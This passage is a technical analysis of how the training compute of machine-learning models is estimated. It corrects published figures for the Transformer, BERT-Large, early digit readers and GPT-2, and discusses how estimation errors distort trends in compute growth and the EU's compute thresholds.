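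The count implies that the P100s ran at 42% of their 32-bit peak, which is plausible for a well-optimized run on one machine. The smaller "base" model has 65 million parameters and trained for 100,000 steps, which works out to 9.8 × 10^17 FLOP. Vaswani and colleagues give 3.3 × 10^18, so its utilization was about 30%. Utilization tends to be lower when the matrices are smaller. The published totals are therefore too high by a factor of 2.4 for the big model and 3.4 for the base model, and the ratio of the two models' compute is also wrong.

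Patterson and colleagues list a measured speed of 6.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s for the big Transformer on a P100. Eight GPUs at that speed for 3.5 days would perform 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP, about 70% more than the operation count. The measurement may come from a later run with different settings or software. It may also include work on padding, the filler that brings the sentences in a batch to the same length. Vaswani and colleagues grouped sentences of similar length, which reduces padding but doesn't eliminate it. The operation count is probably the better figure because it uses the stated model and batch sizes, but it could be somewhat low if the batches contained a lot of padding.

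### The wrong input width in Epoch AI's example

Epoch AI uses the big Transformer as its worked example of operation counting and gets 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. This is 27% below the count above, and most of the gap comes from one number.

The attention layers have 16 heads, and each head's query, key and value matrices turn a token's 1,024 numbers into 64. The input width in the formula should therefore be 1,024 and the output width 64. Epoch AI enters 64 for both, which would be right only if each head received a sixteenth of the token's numbers. Vaswani and colleagues define each matrix with as many rows as the full model width, so each head receives all 1,024.

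| | Epoch AI's example | With an input width of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| One attention sublayer (FLOP per token) | 2.6 × 10^6 | 8.5 × 10^6 |
| All encoder and decoder layers | 2.5 × 10^8 | 3.5 × 10^8 |
| Output matrix | 6.1 × 10^7 | 6.1 × 10^7 |
| Whole forward pass | 3.1 × 10^8 | 4.2 × 10^8 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 7.0 × 10^18 | 9.3 × 10^18 |

The remaining 3% comes from the vocabulary, which the example takes to be 30,000 tokens instead of 37,000.

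The example includes a check that could have exposed the mistake. It adds up the parameters in the same way and compares the total with the 213 million in the paper. The wrong width gives the encoder and decoder 123 million weights instead of 176 million, so the total should be too low. However, the example's total is 215 million, which appears to match the paper's figure very closely.

The check succeeds because a second error roughly offsets the missing attention weights. Epoch AI counts two embedding tables and an output matrix, each with 31 million parameters, but the model uses one matrix for all three. The two extra copies add 61 million parameters, while the missing attention weights remove 53 million. The extra embedding tables don't offset the missing weights in the compute estimate, because looking up an embedding counts as zero operations.

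Epoch AI's earlier guide to estimating training compute already had the wrong width, but the parameter check appears only on the current methods page. A parameter check is still worth doing, as the AlexNet example showed, but it is more reliable when the estimator compares each part of the model separately. Here, such a check would have compared the example's 1.2 million weights per attention sublayer with the 4.2 million given by 4d².

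### BERT-Large

BERT is a Google language model. Training hides 15% of the tokens in a text, and the model learns to predict them from the words on both sides. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two sizes of the model. The larger, BERT-Large, has 24 layers, a width of 1,024 and 340 million parameters.

The compute appendix of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, estimates that training BERT-Large took 5.3 × 10^20 FLOP. *ELECTRA* puts it at 1.9 × 10^20. Both figures come from counting operations for models of nearly the same size. The estimates differ mainly in the number of tokens processed and the number of operations per token.

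Devlin and colleagues trained for a million steps with 256 sequences per batch. Sequences could be up to 512 tokens long, but to save time the team used a length of 128 for the first 90% of the steps and 512 only for the last 10%:

900,000 × 256 × 128 + 100,000 × 256 × 512 = 42.6 × 10^9 tokens

With the six-operations rule, the total is

6 × 340 × 10^6 × 42.6 × 10^9 = 8.7 × 10^19 FLOP

A layer-by-layer count gives 8.1 × 10^19. This is slightly lower because the model looks up its embeddings without arithmetic and computes vocabulary scores only for the masked tokens. The attention comparisons between tokens add back part of the difference.

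Using 512 tokens for every step would give 131 billion tokens and 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP, three times as much. This mistake is easy to make because the paper describes a batch as 256 × 512 = 128,000 tokens and the whole run as about 40 epochs over 3.3 billion words. The run would reach 40 epochs only if every sequence had 512 tokens. Komatsuzaki's figure of 40 for BERT probably comes from the paper's description. With the shorter sequences, the run is about 13 epochs, or fewer if the corpus has more tokens than words.

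Fine-tuning adds little to the total. Devlin and colleagues write that each of the paper's results takes at most an hour to reproduce from the pretrained model on one four-chip Google TPU device. Even running at full speed, four TPU v2 chips would perform less than 1% of the pretraining compute in an hour.

### The assumptions behind the two published figures

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* multiplies 6 by 355 million parameters by 250 billion tokens. The parameter count is 4% too high and may belong to RoBERTa, a later version of BERT with a larger vocabulary, which *ELECTRA* lists at 356 million parameters. The token count matters far more, because it is nearly twice what even a run with 512-token sequences throughout would have processed and almost six times the 42.6 billion. The appendix gives no source for the token count. It also leaves out the attention comparisons, but these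 add only 2% to BERT-Large's operations with 128-token sequences and 8% with 512.

The figure in *ELECTRA* is easier to trace because the paper lists its counting assumptions. It counts a multiply-add as two operations, as is usual. It counts an exponential as one operation, like an addition, which makes little difference because matrix multiplications account for most of the compute. It assumes that the backward pass takes as much compute as the forward pass, so it multiplies the forward-pass compute by 2 instead of 3. It also counts each embedding lookup as a multiplication by the whole table.

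These assumptions reproduce the published total if every sequence has 512 tokens:

| Operation | Forward-pass FLOP per token (millions) |
|---|---|
| Attention and fully connected layers | 604 |
| Comparisons between tokens | 50 |
| Embedding lookup as a full multiplication | 61 |
| Scoring the vocabulary for 15% of tokens | 9 |
| Total | 725 |

Doubling this for the backward pass and multiplying by 131 billion tokens gives 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. The same method gives 6.3 × 10^19 for BERT-Base, close to the 6.4 × 10^19 in *ELECTRA*.

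Two of the errors partly offset each other. Using 512 tokens throughout makes the total about three times too high, while omitting a third of the forward and backward compute lowers it. Correcting only the multiplier would raise the estimate to 2.9 × 10^20, further from the count based on the stated sequence lengths. The same correction gives 9.6 × 10^19 for BERT-Base, which is also too high if that run used mostly short sequences.

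Counting the lookups in full makes a smaller difference, adding 9% to the forward pass for BERT-Large and about 24% for BERT-Base, where the table is large compared with the rest of the model. *ELECTRA* counts them this way because picking out single rows of a table can be slow, and on some chips the full multiplication is faster. The chips may therefore have performed these operations, but the model doesn't require them, and the usual definition of training compute leaves them out.

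*ELECTRA* reports a second BERT-Large, which its team trained for 464,000 steps with 2,048 sequences per batch. At 512 tokens per sequence, that is 487 billion tokens, and 1.45 × 10^9 FLOP per token gives the published 7.1 × 10^20. According to the paper, the original BERT-Large used 0.27 times as much compute as this version. If the original run used mostly 128-token sequences and the later one used 512 throughout, the ratio is closer to 0.09. The low multiplier doesn't affect the ratio because it applies to both runs, but a difference in sequence length does.

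### Checking BERT-Large against its hardware

BERT-Large trained for four days on 64 TPU chips. Devlin and colleagues don't state the TPU version. With peaks of 46 × 10^12 FLOP/s for a v2 chip and 123 × 10^12 for a v3 chip, the estimates imply these rates:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Utilization if TPU v2 | Utilization if TPU v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.7 × 10^19 | 128 tokens for 90% of steps | 9% | 3% |
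| 1.9 × 10^20 | *ELECTRA* | 19% | 7% |
| 2.7 × 10^20 | 512 tokens throughout | 26% | 10% |
| 5.3 × 10^20 | GPT-3 paper | 52% | 20% |

The lowest estimate fits the hardware poorly. Patterson and colleagues give utilization rates of 28% to 63% for Google models on TPUs. At a typical 30%, a hardware estimate for v2 chips would give 3.1 × 10^20 FLOP, three and a half times the count.

A very low rate is possible, though. With 256 sequences across 64 chips, each chip processed only four sequences per step, or 512 tokens when the sequences were short, which is probably too few to keep it busy. *ELECTRA* also reports a BERT-Base run of four days on 16 TPU v3s. If those are single chips and the sequences had 512 tokens, the run's utilization was about 13%. *ELECTRA* notes that some of its training times come from unoptimized code.

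The schedule can also be read another way, because Devlin and colleagues give the batch size both as 256 sequences and as 128,000 tokens, which agree only at 512 tokens per sequence. If the team kept the number of tokens constant, it would have put 1,024 short sequences in each batch. The run would then have processed 131 billion tokens after all, which fits the 40 epochs and gives a normal 26% utilization on v2 chips.

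But shortening the sequences would then have saved only about 5% of the compute, all of it in the comparisons between tokens. Devlin and colleagues say they did this to speed up training, and 5% seems a small gain for that purpose. *Efficient pre-training objectives for Transformers* (2021) adopts what it describes as BERT's setting and uses a batch size of 256, with 900,000 steps at 128 tokens and 100,000 at 512. This shows how other researchers understood the schedule, but it isn't independent evidence of what Google did.

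The literal reading gives 8.7 × 10^19 FLOP, which is the better central estimate, but 2.7 × 10^20 is a serious alternative. The original settings file or a training log would show which is correct. The GPT-3 paper's figure is too high on either reading.

### The estimates side by side

The counts in the table use the model sizes and schedules in the original papers.

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Origin | Source of the gap |
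|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq, one network | 2.2 × 10^18 | Count from the paper | – |
| | 7.3 × 10^18 | OpenAI, operation count | Parameter count used as multiply-adds per word; apparently 5 epochs instead of 7.5 |
| | 8.1 × 10^18 | OpenAI, hardware | Assumed 33% utilization; the count implies 9% |
| Seq2Seq, five networks | 1.1 × 10^19 | Count from the paper | – |
| | 4.0 × 10^19 | Hernandez and Brown | Apparently five times OpenAI's hardware estimate |
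| Transformer (big) | 9.6 × 10^18 | Count from the paper | – |
| | 2.3 × 10^19 | Vaswani and colleagues | GPU time at essentially full 32-bit speed |
| | 7.7 × 10^18 | OpenAI | Probably the same GPU time at 33%; the count implies 42% |
| | 7.0 × 10^18 | Epoch AI | Attention input width of 64 instead of 1,024; smaller vocabulary |
| BERT-Large | 8.7 × 10^19 | Count from the paper, 256 sequences per batch | – |
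| | 2.7 × 10^20 | Count from the paper, 128,000 tokens per batch | Different reading of the batch size |
| | 1.9 × 10^20 | *ELECTRA* | 512 tokens throughout; multiplier of 2 instead of 3; embedding lookups counted in full |
| | 5.3 × 10^20 | *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* | Unexplained 250 billion tokens; slightly too many parameters |

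## Rebuilding and retraining old models as a check

Outsiders rarely have the training logs that would settle questions like the one about BERT-Large's batches, but they can re-implement the model from its description and train the copy. A counting program run on the copy gives the number of operations per example, and training it shows how many epochs the design needs to reach a given accuracy.

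Retraining a copy of an old model doesn't reveal how many epochs the original team ran. For example, Hernandez and Brown's GoogLeNet needed eight epochs to match AlexNet, which is only a rough lower limit on the number in the original GoogLeNet run. The copy's training time doesn't reveal the original's either, because the copy runs on newer chips with newer software.

### A digit reader from 1989

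LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, described a network that reads handwritten digits from US mail. Its input is a greyscale image of 16 × 16 pixels. Two convolutional layers with 5 × 5 filters come first, then two fully connected layers. The network has 64,660 connections and 9,760 free parameters, and the layer sizes reproduce both totals if every unit has its own bias:

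| Layer | Units | Connections per unit, with bias | Connections | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 768 | 26 | 19,968 | 1,068 |
| Convolution 2 | 192 | 201 | 38,592 | 2,592 |
| Fully connected | 30 | 193 | 5,790 | 5,790 |
| Output | 10 | 31 | 310 | 310 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 64,660 | 9,760 |

Training made 23 passes through 7,291 digits, or 167,693 presentations. At six operations per connection, that comes to

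167,693 × 64,660 × 6 = 6.5 × 10^10 FLOP

The parameter rule would give 9.8 × 10^9, too low by a factor of 6.6.

The first convolution has 30% of the multiply-adds and passes no errors back, and the biases need no multiplication. Allowing for both lowers the total slightly, to 5.8 × 10^10. But the original code used a variant of Newton's method, which also needs estimates of second derivatives. If it calculated them for every digit, the extra work would be about the same as another backward pass, and the total would rise to 9.4 × 10^10. Both figures are within 50% of the simple count.

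The original run took three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation, so the machine averaged 0.25 million FLOP/s. At the 17% utilization that OpenAI assumes for CPUs, its peak would have been about 1.5 million FLOP/s, which is plausible for a late-1980s workstation. A utilization of 17% is also plausible for this network. LeCun's group ran the trained network on a signal-processing chip with a peak of 12.5 million multiply-adds per second. The chip classified 30 digits per second, which used 15% of that peak.

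Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the digit reader in 2022 and had to guess several details. The original dataset seems to have disappeared, so he shrank images from MNIST, a later and larger set of digits, to the right size. The 1989 paper also doesn't specify which parts of the first layer feed which parts of the second. These gaps don't affect the operation count, because the number of connections is known, but they may affect accuracy. The copy misread 82 of the 2,007 test digits, while the original's 5.0% error rate corresponds to about 100.

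The copy trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop, nearly 3,000 times as fast as the original. It ran slower on an A100 than on the laptop, because a tiny network that processes one digit at a time leaves such a chip almost idle. An estimator who knew only that a run had taken 90 seconds on one A100, and who assumed it used 33% of the chip's 16-bit peak, would get 9 × 10^15 FLOP, more than 100,000 times the operation count.

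Karpathy then added later techniques and cut the errors from 82 to 32. The final version made 80 passes instead of 23, which is 3.5 times the compute, although Erdil and Besiroglu cite the result as a gain that needed no additional compute or data. When he kept to 23 passes, changing the error measure and update rule only cut the errors to 72. But extra passes did little for the original design, so much of the improvement did come from the newer methods.

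### Why figures from before 2012 are rougher

OpenAI aimed to estimate training compute within a factor of two or three for models from 2012 onward, but only within a factor of ten for earlier ones. Computers varied much more in design before 2012, so a missing hardware detail leaves more room for error. Where it could, the team programmed the old models itself, which removes the need to know the original hardware.

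The digit reader needs nothing like a tenfold margin, because the number of connections, examples and passes is known. Its 1998 successor, LeNet-5, shows how far a hardware estimate can miss. The layer sizes give 340,908 connections, and training took about 20 epochs of 60,000 digits:

340,908 × 6 × 20 × 60,000 = 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP

The run took two to three days on one 200 MHz processor. If that processor could finish a multiplication and an addition in every clock cycle, its peak was 400 million FLOP/s. Two and a half days at 17% utilization would be 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP, six times the count. The count implies a utilization under 3%.

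The rebuilt model also has to be the version described in the paper. "LeNet" is a family of networks from the late 1980s and 1990s, and the name without a number usually means the 1998 version. If someone counts the operations in a ready-made LeNet and uses that count for the 1989 paper, their estimate of the compute per digit will be too high by a factor of five.

### Retraining image networks with one recipe

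Hernandez and Brown had to retrain the networks they compared with AlexNet, because papers usually report only the final accuracy. They took PyTorch's example models, added existing code for two network families that PyTorch lacked, and trained almost all of them the same way, for 90 epochs with batches of 256 images. For each network they recorded the first epoch in which it did at least as well as their own AlexNet.

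Hernandez and Brown's results depended heavily on the learning rate schedule. PyTorch's suggested schedule keeps the rate constant for 30 epochs and then divides it by ten. With that schedule, many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at epoch 31, so the measurement mostly reflected when the rate dropped. They replaced the steps with a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy. ResNet-50 then needed eight epochs to reach AlexNet's accuracy, and ResNet-18 needed 15. If both had previously needed 31, the new schedule alone made them look 3.9 and 2.1 times as efficient.

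AlexNet kept its original schedule, which divides the learning rate by ten every 30 epochs. It reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 epochs, just after the second drop, and gained only 0.3 percentage points more by epoch 90. Hernandez and Brown point out that stopping at epoch 62 would have lowered their 44-fold gain to 30-fold.

The EfficientNet result behind the 44-fold figure did not use the common recipe. Mingxing Tan, one of EfficientNet's developers, supplied the learning curve and ran an extra experiment that shortened the warm-up, a period of gradually rising learning rates, from five epochs to one. EfficientNet-b0 then matched AlexNet in four epochs, one fewer than the usual warm-up takes.

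The copies were mostly less accurate than the published models. Hernandez and Brown list these shares of test images for which the right answer was among the network's top five guesses:

| Network | Retrained | PyTorch's own figure | Figure listed for the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.0% | 79.1% | 83.0% |
| VGG-11 | 86.8% | 88.6% | 93.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 88.0% | 89.5% | 89.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.8% | 92.9% | 93.3% |
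| SqueezeNet | 80.6% | 80.6% | 80.3% |

The two largest gaps are partly due to mismatched comparisons. Hernandez and Brown tested each network on one crop from the centre of each photograph, while AlexNet's developers averaged over ten. AlexNet's 83.0% also comes from the 2010 contest images. In the 2012 contest, a single network scored 81.8%. VGG's 93.0% comes from a deeper network and a more elaborate test. In a simpler test, Simonyan and Zisserman's 11-layer version scored 89.6%, so the real shortfall is closer to three points than six.

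A weaker AlexNet lowers the accuracy threshold that every later network has to reach. If the threshold were 81.8%, SqueezeNet would never have reached it, and the others would have needed more epochs. But a threshold from a ten-crop test would be too high for networks tested on one crop, so 79% may be about right. Hernandez and Brown also understood that the PyTorch version starts from better initial weights than the original did, which helps the old design and makes the measured progress smaller.

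### The case for leaving copies out

Erdil and Besiroglu excluded re-implementations from their dataset of image models. Their first reason was that the reported performance of re-implementations is unreliable, and Hernandez and Brown's results offer some support for this. Hernandez and Brown's MobileNet v2 reached 68.5% top-1 accuracy, compared with 72.0% in the original paper, and their ShuffleNet v1 reached 64.6%, compared with 67.6%. Both original papers may have tested on a single central crop of each image, as Hernandez and Brown did, so differences in testing don't obviously explain the gaps.

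The second reason is weaker. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that copies benefit from later software, such as faster GPU libraries, and that this hides some of the progress since the original. Both teams worked mainly from operation counts, however, and faster software shortens the run without changing the number of operations the model requires. The objection would be stronger against a comparison of training times. Newer software can still lower an operation count indirectly if its default settings help the old network learn in fewer epochs.

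A third argument is that some newer designs are better only when they are large, so a small test can make them look worse than they are. Karpathy tried a miniature Transformer on the 1989 digits with about as many parameters and operations as the convolutional network, and it performed worse. Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that models should be judged at the size their developers chose.

An original paper usually reports only one final accuracy, measured in its own way, and the compute behind it has to be reconstructed, which introduces errors. Retraining produces a full learning curve for every network, using the same data, test and program for counting operations. This makes it better for a controlled comparison, provided the training recipe is fair to each network. An estimate of a historical run's compute still has to take the number of examples processed from the original paper. A rebuilt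 copy of the model is useful there mainly for counting operations.

The original learning curve would be a better check than rebuilding or retraining the model. Hernandez and Brown got some points on the Transformer's curve from Niki Parmar, one of its developers. These points show that the base model reached Seq2Seq's translation score about 20% of the way through its training run. A rerun with different code could have given a different percentage. Hernandez and Brown suggest that researchers publish learning curves along with their training compute.

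### What GPT-2 reproductions reveal about the original

GPT-2 might seem an ideal case for a rerun, because its architecture is public and OpenAI never reported the number of epochs. Willison (2024), in *28th May 2024*, a weblog entry, describes how Karpathy's program llm.c trained a copy of the smallest version in 90 minutes on eight A100s, for about $20. It has 124 million parameters and processed 10 billion tokens:

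6 × 124 × 10^6 × 10^10 = 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP

That is 55% of what the eight chips could have done at full speed. The rate is high largely because of software written for this one job.

The 10 billion tokens match Thomas's estimate for the size of GPT-2's dataset, but they are not evidence that OpenAI made a single pass, because Karpathy chose the length of the run and used a different dataset, FineWeb. The same entry quotes Karpathy as saying that the GPT-3 models, which hardly differ from GPT-2 in design, all trained on 300 billion tokens. So two models with nearly the same architecture and size can differ 30-fold in training compute, and rebuilding the architecture can't show how much compute the original used.

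Later reproductions aim only to match GPT-2's performance. According to gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* (2026), Karpathy trained a model at the level of the largest GPT-2 in three hours for $72, compared with $43,000 for the original. The $43,000 looks like a new piece of evidence about OpenAI's run, but it is almost certainly a calculation from the hardware and duration that Karpathy had already given:

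32 × 168 hours × $8 = $43,008

The price of eight dollars an hour matches Google's list price for a TPU v3 device with four chips. This supports reading the "32 chips" as 32 such devices, or 128 chips, and so supports the higher estimates of GPT-2's compute.

The cheap run also provides a rough check on the lowest estimate. It used eight NVIDIA H100s for three hours, which could have performed at most 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP at their 16-bit peak, or 4.3 × 10^19 at half that speed. If OpenAI had made only one pass through 10 billion tokens, its run would have taken 9 × 10^19 FLOP. Seven years of better designs, data and training methods would then have saved only about half of the compute, which is hard to believe. The estimate of 2.7 to 3.7 × 10^21 from the TPU time implies a saving of 60- to 90-fold. This is weak evidence, since "GPT-2 level" depends on the choice of test, but like the TPU time,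 it suggests that the lowest estimate is too low.

The fastest reproduction of GPT-2 will keep changing. Karpathy set up a public leaderboard for the fastest training run to reach GPT-2's level, and Willison describes a system in which a coding agent runs hundreds of experiments to improve training for nanochat, Karpathy's small language model. Each improvement lowers the compute needed today but is not evidence of how much OpenAI used in 2019.

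### Retraining language models from before the Transformer

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained old language-model designs in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to find out where efficiency gains had come from. They compared an LSTM with two Transformers. The "Modern" Transformer had current components, and the "Retro" one had the same components except for an older activation function, normalization method, positional encoding and learning rate schedule. All three used the same web text and vocabulary. For each design, the team tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes and fitted a curve to choose the rate for every run. They calculated training compute by measuring the operations in one batch with PyTorch's profiler and multiplying by the number of steps.

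Gundlach and colleagues based their LSTM on a strong set-up from 2017 but removed its dropout, which was there to keep the network from memorizing a small dataset. They removed it because it did harm when there was plenty of web text. In a test on a small LSTM, the loss (a measure of prediction error) was 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without it. The change makes the comparison fairer to the LSTM as a design, but it also means that nobody trained this exact network in 2017.

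The advantage of the Transformer grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that no model could get below a loss of 1.9 on this text and fitted the remainder with the formula

loss − 1.9 = A × compute^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for the Modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Halving the remaining loss therefore takes about 1,700 times as much compute for the Modern Transformer and 31,000 times as much for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Modern Transformer to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The Retro Transformer had an α of 0.089, so the newer components made little difference to the trend.

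A single rerun at a small size would have shown a gain of roughly eightfold, while extending the curves to the compute budgets of 2017 gives 77-fold, which supports Erdil and Besiroglu's argument about scale. Combining gains from separate experiments is also risky. The gains from individual changes multiply to 21.7, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

The larger figures rest on a long extrapolation. The biggest Transformer had 29 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues extend the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 65,000 times as much, and estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold by 2023 from all the advances they considered. If the gap between the two exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves held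 fixed at 10^16 FLOP. They acknowledge that better settings for large LSTMs might exist, since researchers have put far less effort into scaling LSTMs than Transformers.

The models are also so small that the output matrix, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, holds 94% of the weights in the largest LSTM, about 44% in the largest Transformer, and nearly all of them in the smallest models of both types. Much of the compute in these experiments therefore went into scoring the vocabulary, and that share fell much faster for the Transformer than for the LSTM as the models grew. A similar effect distorted Kaplan and colleagues' scaling trends, so the exponents may not hold for models large enough that scoring the vocabulary takes little of the compute.

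## How accurate the estimates are and what their errors do to trends

OpenAI aimed for its compute estimates to be accurate within a factor of two to three for models from 2012 onward and within a factor of ten for older ones. Sevilla and colleagues expected most estimates in their dataset to be right within a factor of about two. They based this on Epoch AI's comparison of the two estimation methods, whose results differed by at most a factor of 1.7 for the few models where both could be used.

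Epoch AI grades each entry in its current database. Each grade states a factor, and the true value should lie within that factor of the estimate 90% of the time.

| Grade | Factor either way | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | The developer reported everything, or only the utilization is a guess |
| Likely | 10 | MedBERT, whose number format is unknown |
| Speculative | 31 | GPT-4, whose chips and training time come from secondhand reports |

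Each grade covers training compute, parameters and dataset size together and reflects the least certain of the three. So a model with a well-documented training run but an unknown dataset size can get a poor grade even if its compute estimate is good.

The "Confident" grade can also overstate an estimate's accuracy. Epoch AI reasons that language models typically run at 30–50% utilization, so a guess can't be far off. But GPT-3 ran at 20%, operation counts imply 9% for Seq2Seq, and the image network EfficientNet-B0 ran at about 4%. Assuming 40% for all three would give estimates that are too high by factors of 2, 4.4 and 10, and only the GPT-3 estimate would fall within the range for "Confident".

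### Whether well-documented models represent the rest

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the two routes on 23 models. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 (± 0.68), with an R² of 0.897, meaning that one set of figures accounts for about 90% of the variation in the other. The sample is larger than the earlier comparison's but not independent of it, because the models come from Epoch AI's database and two of the study's four authors also worked on Epoch AI's guide.

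The R² can be high even when the estimates have large errors, because models differ so much in size. If their compute has a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, an R² of 0.9 on a logarithmic scale still allows typical errors of a factor of three.

The sample is also favourable because Erben and colleagues used only models whose developers had disclosed the architecture, the amount of data, the chips and the training time, all of which are needed to compare the routes. Most papers omit at least one of them. The study gives 20–60% as the usual utilization for language models, and within that range a guess of 35% is off by at most a factor of about 1.7. Utilization for older networks, small networks and networks with depthwise convolutions can fall well outside that range.

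Agreement between the routes doesn't prove that either is right. OpenAI's two figures for Seq2Seq agreed closely, yet both were far too high. Several other published estimates are also well above the operation counts:

| Estimate | Compared with the operation count |
|---|---|
| Seq2Seq, OpenAI | 3.3 and 3.7 times as high |
| Transformer (big), original paper | 2.4 times |
| Transformer (base), original paper | 3.4 times |
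| Image GPT, Epoch AI | 2.7 or nearly 7 times, depending on the version |
| BERT-Large, GPT-3 paper | 2 or 6 times, depending on the batch size |

Published figures disagree on these cases, so they can't show how common such errors are. But they do show that estimates can be off by more than a factor of two, even for famous models with detailed papers. All of these large errors are overestimates, and several come from assuming that the chips ran faster than they did.

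Sevilla and colleagues reported that outsiders had suggested few corrections to their dataset. That is only weak evidence of accuracy, since checking a single model can take hours.

### The EU's margin for new models

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) require much better accuracy. An annex describes the same two routes and lets providers use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. If a provider reports 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

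Developers can achieve this because they have their own logs, but outsiders usually can't. If the chips and hours are exact and the estimate assumes 50% utilization, the true rate has to be between 35% and 65%. The annex itself assumes 50% for an image model that took 200,000 hours on A100s:

200,000 × 3,600 × 300 × 10^12 × 0.5 = 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

At 30% utilization, the total would be 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 40% lower and below the guidelines' indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP for a general-purpose model. Even a measured utilization may not give an accurate total. For Reflection's Beam model, the total calculated from the reported average rate was 41% above the operation count.

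Operation counting stays within the margin more easily for large language models. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with the six-operations rule and 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP with a detailed count, a difference of 6%. About 5% of that model's training used texts of 131,000 tokens, and the rest used texts of about 8,000.

However, the Commission's condition for using the rule contains an error. In a footnote, the Commission says the number of parameters should be significantly larger than a twelfth of the context length in tokens, but the condition should refer to the model's width instead. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the context length divided by 12 times the width gives the compute for comparisons between tokens, as a multiple of the rule's estimate. With a context of 131,072 tokens, a model with only 100,000 parameters would meet the printed condition.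 For a model of width 4,096 trained entirely on texts of that length, the rule would miss nearly three-quarters of the compute.

Disagreement over what to count can also make estimates differ by more than 30%. For models that may pose systemic risk, the Commission includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible, even for samples the developer discards. Erben and colleagues recommended leaving such generation out. Suppose a model generates ten tokens for every one kept, then trains once on the kept tokens. For each kept token, generation takes 20 FLOP per parameter (2 for each of the ten tokens) and training takes 6. The Commission would count all 26, more than four times the 6 that Erben and colleagues would count.

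### Random errors and shared errors

Random errors partly cancel out when estimates for many models are averaged. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 90% interval of a factor of three in either direction corresponds to a standard deviation of log₁₀(3) / 1.645 = 0.29 orders of magnitude. The average of 25 such estimates has a standard deviation of 0.29 / √25 = 0.058 orders of magnitude, or about 14%.

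Errors shared by all the estimates don't average out as more models are added. If an estimator assumes 33% utilization for models that really ran at 20%, every hardware-based estimate is 1.65 times too high. An error like this raises the whole trend line but doesn't change its slope, as long as it is the same in every year.

Errors change the slope of a trend if their size changes over time. Suppose utilization doubled from 20% to 40% over ten years while estimators assumed 33% throughout. They would miss one doubling in compute. If compute appeared to double every six months, there would really have been 21 doublings instead of 20, and the true doubling time would be 5.7 months. The same error matters more when growth is slow. Before 2010, compute doubled about every 21 months, which is 5.6 doublings in ten years. One more doubling would shorten the doubling time to 18 months.

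Default assumptions can cause a similar error. For large corporate models, Epoch AI assumes 32-bit arithmetic by default before 2019 and the fastest format from 2019 onward, which raises a V100 estimate eightfold. If papers were spread evenly from 2010 to 2022 and every estimate from 2019 onward were three times too high, a true doubling time of 6.5 months would appear to be 6.0 months.

A change in estimation method over time can also distort the trend. If most early estimates come from operation counts and most later ones from hardware details, any systematic difference between the two methods will look like growth or decline in training compute. Analysts can check for this by fitting the trend separately to each type of estimate.

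Sevilla and colleagues allowed for random errors in their estimates, but not for errors that shift many estimates in the same direction. They refitted their trends on 1,000 random resamplings of the models, each time multiplying every estimate by its own random number between ½ and 2. For all models from 2010 to 2022, this gave a doubling time of 5.6 months, with a 95% interval of 5.0 to 6.2. Because the adjustments were independent, they mostly cancelled out.

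The choice of models and dates can matter more than either kind of error. In the same dataset, the doubling time is 3.7 months from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaZero at the end of 2017, but 5.7 months from AlexNet to early 2022. The figure for the shorter period is close to OpenAI's 3.4 months, so differences between the two teams' compute estimates probably explain little of the gap between their headline results.

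### A trend through two points

A trend based on only two models is far more sensitive to errors in either one. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years. The halving time is the period divided by the number of halvings:

84 months / log₂(44) = 84 / 5.46 = 15.4 months

The estimates give a 44-fold gain and a halving time of 16 months. If AlexNet's figure were twice the true value, the true gain would be 22-fold and the halving time about 19 months. If it were half the true value, the gain would be 88-fold and the halving time 13 months.

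Both figures can be wrong at once. If the errors are independent, the interval for the ratio is wider than the interval for either figure by a factor of √2 on a logarithmic scale:

| 90% interval for each figure | Interval for the gain | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 17 to 117 | 12 to 21 |
| Factor of 3 ("Confident") | 9 to 208 | 11 to 26 |
| Factor of 10 ("Likely") | 1.7 to 1,140 | 8 to 110 |

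Two "Confident" estimates would therefore leave the halving time uncertain by more than a factor of two, and two "Likely" ones would barely constrain it. The 44-fold result is more accurate because Hernandez and Brown retrained most of the networks and counted operations for all of them, so they didn't have to guess the utilization or the number of epochs.

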